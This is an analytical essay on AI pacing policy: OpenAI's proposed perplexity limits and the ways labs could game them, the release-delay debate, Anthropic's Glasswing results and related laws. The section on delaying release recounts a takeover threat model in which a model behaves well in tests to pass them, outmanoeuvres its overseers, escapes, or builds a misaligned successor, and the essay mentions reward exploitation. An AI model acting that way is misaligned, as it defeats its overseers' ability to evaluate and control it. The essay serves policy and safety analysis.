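Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. For each token in the test text, the evaluator takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The average of these numbers is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

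OpenAI's figures are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms of perplexity, GPT-3.5 was in effect choosing among 2.7 tokens and the 0.76 model among 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

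He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Labs would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. The limits would restrain development, since they would apply whether or not a lab meant to release the model. They would also spare rivals much of the guesswork, because rivals would know that a lab that stopped at the limit was keeping the agreement.

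OpenAI repeated the idea on 30 November and wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org, notes that the company did not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the check. The analysis also looks for an agreement naming who would review the evidence and who could require a pause. Without those details, a lab that had reached the threshold could decide for itself that it had passed the check.

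### Could anyone check it?

OpenAI's published figures are hard for outsiders to verify. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that the company measures perplexity on its own internal source code. Other labs can't repeat the measurement without that code, and if OpenAI published it, other labs could train on it and make the test unreliable.

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded to OpenAI's disclosure by publishing his own company's loss curve. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) called the disclosure a valuable contribution. But according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary, each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their values.

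Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. A single limit per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the threshold than they are. People at OpenAI quickly replied that this was easy to adjust for.

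Comparing models on a common measure does seem easy. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares 19 open-weight models, adjusting for tokens. It tests them on code, web text and other material from after their training data ended, and the choice of material made little difference to the main result. Labs could agree on a similar method, but someone would have to run it on models that only their developers can access.

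Amodei's September plan offers one way to do that. He wants labs to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have, and he called this the key to verifying any commitment about pace. Anthropic promised to do so without waiting for others, and Amodei wrote in November that it had begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator inside each lab could keep a test text secret, run every newly pretrained model on it and report the score. The evaluator would also have to know about every large training run, or a lab could leave one out.

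Even an honestly measured perplexity score can mislead if a lab has tampered with the model. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would surely be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the skills a lab cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agreed that deliberately sabotaging the score would be trivial.

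### What a perplexity limit would miss

The more serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Kaplan stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's reasoning model o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower AECI score (137 against 149). A limit on perplexity would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more advanced model.

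Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph in a similar way. He takes it to show little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining then improved sharply up to GPT-6.2, and the graph shows a further gap between that model and OpenAI's next internal one. He still thinks the measure is useful, and a rival would want it because it reveals something about a model that nobody outside OpenAI can use.

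Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among his 19 models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on an index from the research group Epoch AI, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. That is 52% as fast, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same pattern held at the leading labs, a strict limit could therefore reduce the speed of progress by at most about half. He isn't sure the pattern would hold there, particularly if labs put everything into reinforcement learning because they could no longer improve pretraining.

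According to oaoage, Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss could push development towards reinforcement learning and make it more dangerous. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because models learn to exploit flawed rewards during that stage. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover it, and he has not said what they would be. Anthropic proposes to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

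Other critics would limit a lab's inputs. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on computing power because, he argues, a lab stopped at a capability limit would go on finding better training methods, which it could use as soon as the limit rose, or which China could steal. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of computing power such a cap should cover. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their research, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would restrict safety research and public access, which they want to protect.

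A cap of this kind would suit a rival's question better than perplexity does, because it would cover experiments and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, but it would also need more intrusive checks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some of the necessary information. The company reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures.

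None of these arrangements would bind a lab that stayed outside them. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement among American companies would not be enough. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed, they would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

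## Does withholding release without slowing development reduce risk?

Withholding a model reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse it, at least for a few months. It does much less to reduce the dangers inside the lab, and may increase them if the lab spends those months building on a model that nobody outside the lab can examine. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends partly on how defenders use the time, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best test of that so far.

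### The argument against delaying release alone

The fullest version of the argument is *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from about June 2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It begins with a simplified account of how an AI could seize power. A lab trains a model and uses it internally, where it helps develop a more capable successor. The lab then releases the successor to the public. If the successor wants to take over and can, it does. If not, the lab uses it to develop the next model and the cycle repeats.

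In this account the catastrophe follows a public release, but the author thinks a safety check just before release would come too late. The successor's goals depend on the earlier model that did the research, for example through the training data it wrote. The check could also fail or be bypassed. A model able to take over might behave well in tests in order to pass them, or outmanoeuvre the people trying to contain it. Competition from other companies or countries might push the lab to release such a useful model. The model could also escape, or someone could steal it and run it elsewhere.

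In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, and in 2030 one of its descendants kills off humanity. A 2030 rule on public release would come years after the decision that mattered, which was letting Agent-4 do the research.

The argument so far shows only that delaying release is weak protection. The claim that delay does harm rests on what people outside the lab lose. They see less of what AI can do, so they react later. Fewer companies and governments have the strongest AI capabilities, so power is more concentrated. Outside safety researchers can neither study the best models nor use them to speed up their own work. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the lab also slows development and internal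 use.

These losses grow as progress speeds up because, as Patel points out, the same number of months then represents a larger gap in capability. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, uses an AI Futures forecasting model to estimate this gap roughly. In its example for June 2028, the best internal AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast, while AI that lags by three months makes it about 2 times as fast. By February 2029, the speed-up is 84 times with the best internal AI, 9 times with a three-month lag, and 3.3 times with a six-month lag. The author expects these numbers to overstate the gap, since outsiders mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecasts earlier, so the dates are probably too late.

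One reader of *Beware delaying public deployment* wondered why it focuses on a takeover after release, when a takeover from inside the lab seems much more likely. The author had argued that a model would need to be more capable to take over from inside than after release. If the reader is right, the case for slowing internal use is even stronger, but releasing the model would do less to reduce the risk.

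The argument also assumes that people need to use a model before they take it seriously. But in April 2026, Mythos Preview alarmed security experts and policymakers who had never used it. Publicly describing what a model can do may therefore bring some of the benefits of releasing it.

### What delay can achieve

*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The effect over the next few years is less clear, because releasing models step by step shows people the risks and lets more defenders prepare. In the long run, it argues, delay probably makes misuse worse. If the worst dangers come from technologies that a future superintelligence invents, how well society has handled AI until then matters most, and particular defences against today's attacks matter less.

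The answer also depends on the type of danger. Defending against biological attacks is probably harder than defending against hacking, but a lab can train a model to refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering defenders much. Refusing to help with hacking, however, hinders people who repair software. This is a good reason to give vetted defenders separate access to a model with strong hacking abilities, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

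A lab could go further and always keep its public models well behind its best ones, giving defenders a permanent advantage. The author thinks this might be the best policy against misuse for some years. But it would be expensive and require discipline, and if public models ever did jump forward, society would have had no practice with slightly weaker ones.

Release also helps rivals, who can use a new model for their own research or train their models on its answers (distillation). The author calls this plausibly the biggest drawback of public release, since it speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage. A lab can reduce the problem by making the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do.

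Those refusals hinder the outsiders whom release is supposed to help. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a researcher who works on controlling AI models complained that cybersecurity safeguards had become a serious obstacle, and that Fable's safeguards blocked a broader range of the work. Another commenter wrote that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had no version of Fable without the strict filters on AI research. Safety researchers outside the lab can therefore be unable to use a publicly sold model for work that the lab's own staff can do with it.

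The author thinks it very possible that delaying release is also a first step towards delaying development, and asks people who support delays for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI limited its own use of Astra in the same week that it slowed the release, but the same test results led to both decisions. Anthropic kept training after it withheld Mythos Preview, and did not announce its delay to pretraining until November. The July incidents probably contributed more to that delay than its April decision to withhold the model.

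### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing's partners used the head start, at least in its first weeks. By 22 May, most had each found hundreds of serious (high- or critical-severity) flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

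Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. People checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly.

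Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because projects were still early in the 90 days it allowed them before it would publish a flaw. But Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings on 2 November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). This became the headline of Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), and it sounds like a failure rate of more than 99%.

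That comparison is unfair to Anthropic, because nobody had checked most of the 37,966 findings, let alone reported them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and found that projects had published patches for 629 flaws. The lower figure includes only flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, so the projects had patched about one in eight. That is close to the proportion in May, although the May figure covers only serious flaws.

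The two counts also give different impressions of the trend. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| Flaws in open-source software | Early September | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | +208 |
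| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 | +1,668 |

Even on the more favourable count, Anthropic's models were finding flaws dozens of times faster than people were patching them, because there were too few people to do the work. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) that it had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Its new service shifts this work to maintainers, who can request scans and sort through the results themselves.

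Some of that work is wasted. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports by November, according to Poireault. Of the 34 he had assessed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. Anthropic advertises that 94.2% of its findings are real, but Cornelißen notes that this covers only the 17% or so that outside security firms have checked. Claude also seems to overrate the flaws' severity. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

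Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, so these figures leave out that part of Glasswing's work. It seems to be a large part, since Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data about vulnerabilities.

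The head start was also shorter than the technical lead suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend. But in mid-August, four months after Anthropic's announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai presented GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both models at writing working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted partners two weeks to evaluate the model and then published the weights, so it is now available for anyone to run and can't be withdrawn.

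Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about individual flaws. From January 2027 it will give software makers 30 days to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details, down from 90. Anthropic explains in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The jump in duplicates since September fits this explanation.

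A longer delay would therefore have achieved little for open-source software unless someone had also paid for more people to check and repair it. The delay probably helped more at large companies that could assign their own engineers to this work. It also gave Anthropic time to work on its safeguards, a benefit that didn't depend on how fast anyone patched. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had protections strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Fable 5 went on public sale on 9 June with stronger protections, while Mythos 5 remained restricted, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*.

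How much harm the delay prevented is unknown. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the important ones in time.

### Should every defender have had Mythos?

In April, some security experts and open-source developers argued that the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos Preview, not only those Anthropic had chosen (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*). One of their reasons was that attackers already had good tools. The security company AISLE found that small, freely available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

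However, AISLE had shown those models the faulty sections of code. Spencer Whitman, of the security company Gray Swan, told Nolan that the hard part was finding weak points among millions of lines of code and confirming that an attack worked, which Mythos reportedly did by itself. A skilled attacker could perhaps get similar results from smaller models with better tools and more effort. Releasing Mythos would mostly have helped less skilled attackers.

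By the middle of the year, the critics had a better argument. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complained that defenders had no access to the best American model just as attackers gained a nearly comparable one that they could run in secret. Restricting one lab's model does not protect anyone from attackers who use another lab's open-weight model.

Glasswing's results support the critics on one point. Many organisations maintain their own code and could have fixed the flaws they found with Mythos, although giving it to everyone would also have sent even more reports to overworked volunteers. Anthropic reported that in three weeks customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model on public sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly because they were fixing their own software. The roughly 50 original partners could not stand in for all the banks, hospitals and manufacturers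 that maintain their own code.

*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, treats the decision to hold Mythos back as a sign that Anthropic was serious, but objects to a private company deciding which infrastructure gets defended first. Mythos probably works best on widely used software, which resembles its training data. An attacker who understood medical devices or industrial control systems could still use it against products that Anthropic's engineers don't know how to check. As a compromise, the essay calls for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, without necessarily making the model widely available.

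The essay was right to ask for better figures. Anthropic had said in April that its contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but the maintainers' later ratings were much less favorable. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a short post after the first results, Schneier also wrote that Mythos was not better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI did find a major advance in writing attacks, which is a different skill. If most of Mythos Preview's lead was in writing attacks, its extra ability was more useful to attackers than to defenders, and Anthropic had a better reason to withhold it than its publicity about finding flaws suggests.

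Sharing information this way would answer part of the case against delay, because the public and governments would know what the lab had. But it would not spread the model's power, and safety researchers would still need access to the model for their own work.

### Keeping the best models inside labs for good

Some people now see permanent withholding as a solution. Mills reports that under this proposal, the strongest models would stay inside the top AI companies, and everyone else would benefit through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields.

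*More money with less risk*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3.5, argued that anyone with a machine that could build anything would be foolish to sell cheap access to it. They could earn more, at less risk to the world, by selling a drug than by selling a general system that can design drugs, which customers could also use to write malware.

Labs would gain most from withholding a model if they had a small lead over their rivals. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that such a lab might do best by using its strongest model to build products that competitors can't match with older technology. Many of those competitors would be software companies that now pay to use its models. Withholding the model would also stop rivals from distilling it. But the lab would probably lose most of its income from selling access. Sam Altman rejected the idea in July,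 saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

*How the AI labs make profit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that labs have already begun to shift from selling their models to using them internally. It mentions rumours that one lab is trading on financial markets with its own AI, and cites Anthropic's purchase of Coefficient Bio, which could help it discover drugs. Neither is strong evidence, since a lab could buy a biology company and still sell its best model. *Model access for third-parties* put the chance that Mythos-level models would be the last on general sale at only about 10%, and OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra has since made that look less likely. The same piece considers it more likely than not that labs will not widely release superhuman AI researchers before they reach superintelligence.

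If a lab withheld its models, outside checks on them would be weaker. A customer who buys a drug or a finished program can judge whether it works, but learns little about how the model behaved while making the product. That would leave staff, regulators and invited reviewers to look for problems. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes neutrality rules that would bar labs from cutting off customers who compete with them or favouring their own applications. These rules would restrain a lab that sold its best model only to some customers, but they could help with a lab that sold it to nobody only if a court treated the lab's own product teams as a favoured customer.

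The proposal does nothing about misalignment, because the lab would keep using the model for research. A product that runs on the withheld model could also carry its faults into customers' systems. The proposal would make the gap between internal and public models permanent without slowing work inside the lab. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against this combination.

A policy of withholding every strong model would also deprive outsiders of most of what they can now learn from a release decision, because the lab would withhold harmless models along with alarming ones. Withholding a model would then be no evidence of how risky the lab thought it was. Outsiders could still learn something about the models' capabilities from products and mathematical proofs, but not how safe the developers thought the models were. A public release would be surprising, and might mean that the lab trusted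 the model unusually well or just that it needed money.

### Rules that apply at release and rules that reach inside

Some AI laws make withholding a model more attractive because their more demanding requirements apply before release. *Beware delaying public deployment* cites the EU's AI Act, which requires evaluations and measures against risk before a company puts a very large model on the European market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a large developer to publish a report on a model's catastrophic risks before releasing it. A lab that never releases the model doesn't have to write that report. The paper's list makes the laws look weaker than they are, since both state laws also require plans and confidential summaries about internal use, but those duties don't require a lab to stop using a model.

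The US government's June interventions also mainly concerned outside access, although the author thinks the controls on Fable may have delayed some internal use. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects Washington to like restricted access so much that it tries to make it the general rule. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. That power would cover internal use only if the law defined deployment to include it. The proposal would also require labs to secure their whole development environment, which would help against theft whether or not they released anything.

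Many people also want labs to be legally liable for the harm their models do. The author fears that this would delay public release without limiting internal use, because internal use causes no direct harm. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, since it began in an internal test and damaged another company. Liability could cover a case like that, but it would be much harder to apply to a model that passed a hidden fault to its successor.

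According to Patel, Amodei's November essay proposes requiring a lab to wait before using a newly trained model to help develop a stronger one, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. Patel would also require public access to the model during the wait, for at least 90 days. The public version could have safeguards and refuse to do AI research. Under Patel's rule, for example, Anthropic could have used Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been on sale.

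| Rule or proposal | Effect on release | Effect on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluations and risk measures before sale in the EU | Unclear |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Published risk report before launch | Plans and confidential summaries, but no limit on use |
| Liability for harm | Makes a launch more expensive | Could apply if internal use harms an outsider |
| Anthropic's proposed blocking power | The government could stop a launch | Depends on how the law defines deployment |
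| Amodei's waiting period | None | No help with stronger models for 60 to 90 days at first |
| Patel's amendment | Public access required during the wait | No help with a successor until the public has had the model for 90 days |

In a footnote, *Beware delaying public deployment* also supports releasing a model before using it internally, at least for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research. Both sources would make release a condition of the internal use they consider most dangerous. A lab that thought its model too dangerous for the public would then have to give up using it to build the next one, and outsiders would learn much more from its decision to withhold.

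Patel's version would tempt a lab in a close race to launch with weaker safeguards, because every day spent improving them would postpone the start of the 90 days. Patel says labs should take the time to build proper protections, but the rule doesn't require it. It would need a separate standard for safeguards, and someone other than the lab to decide whether the model met it.
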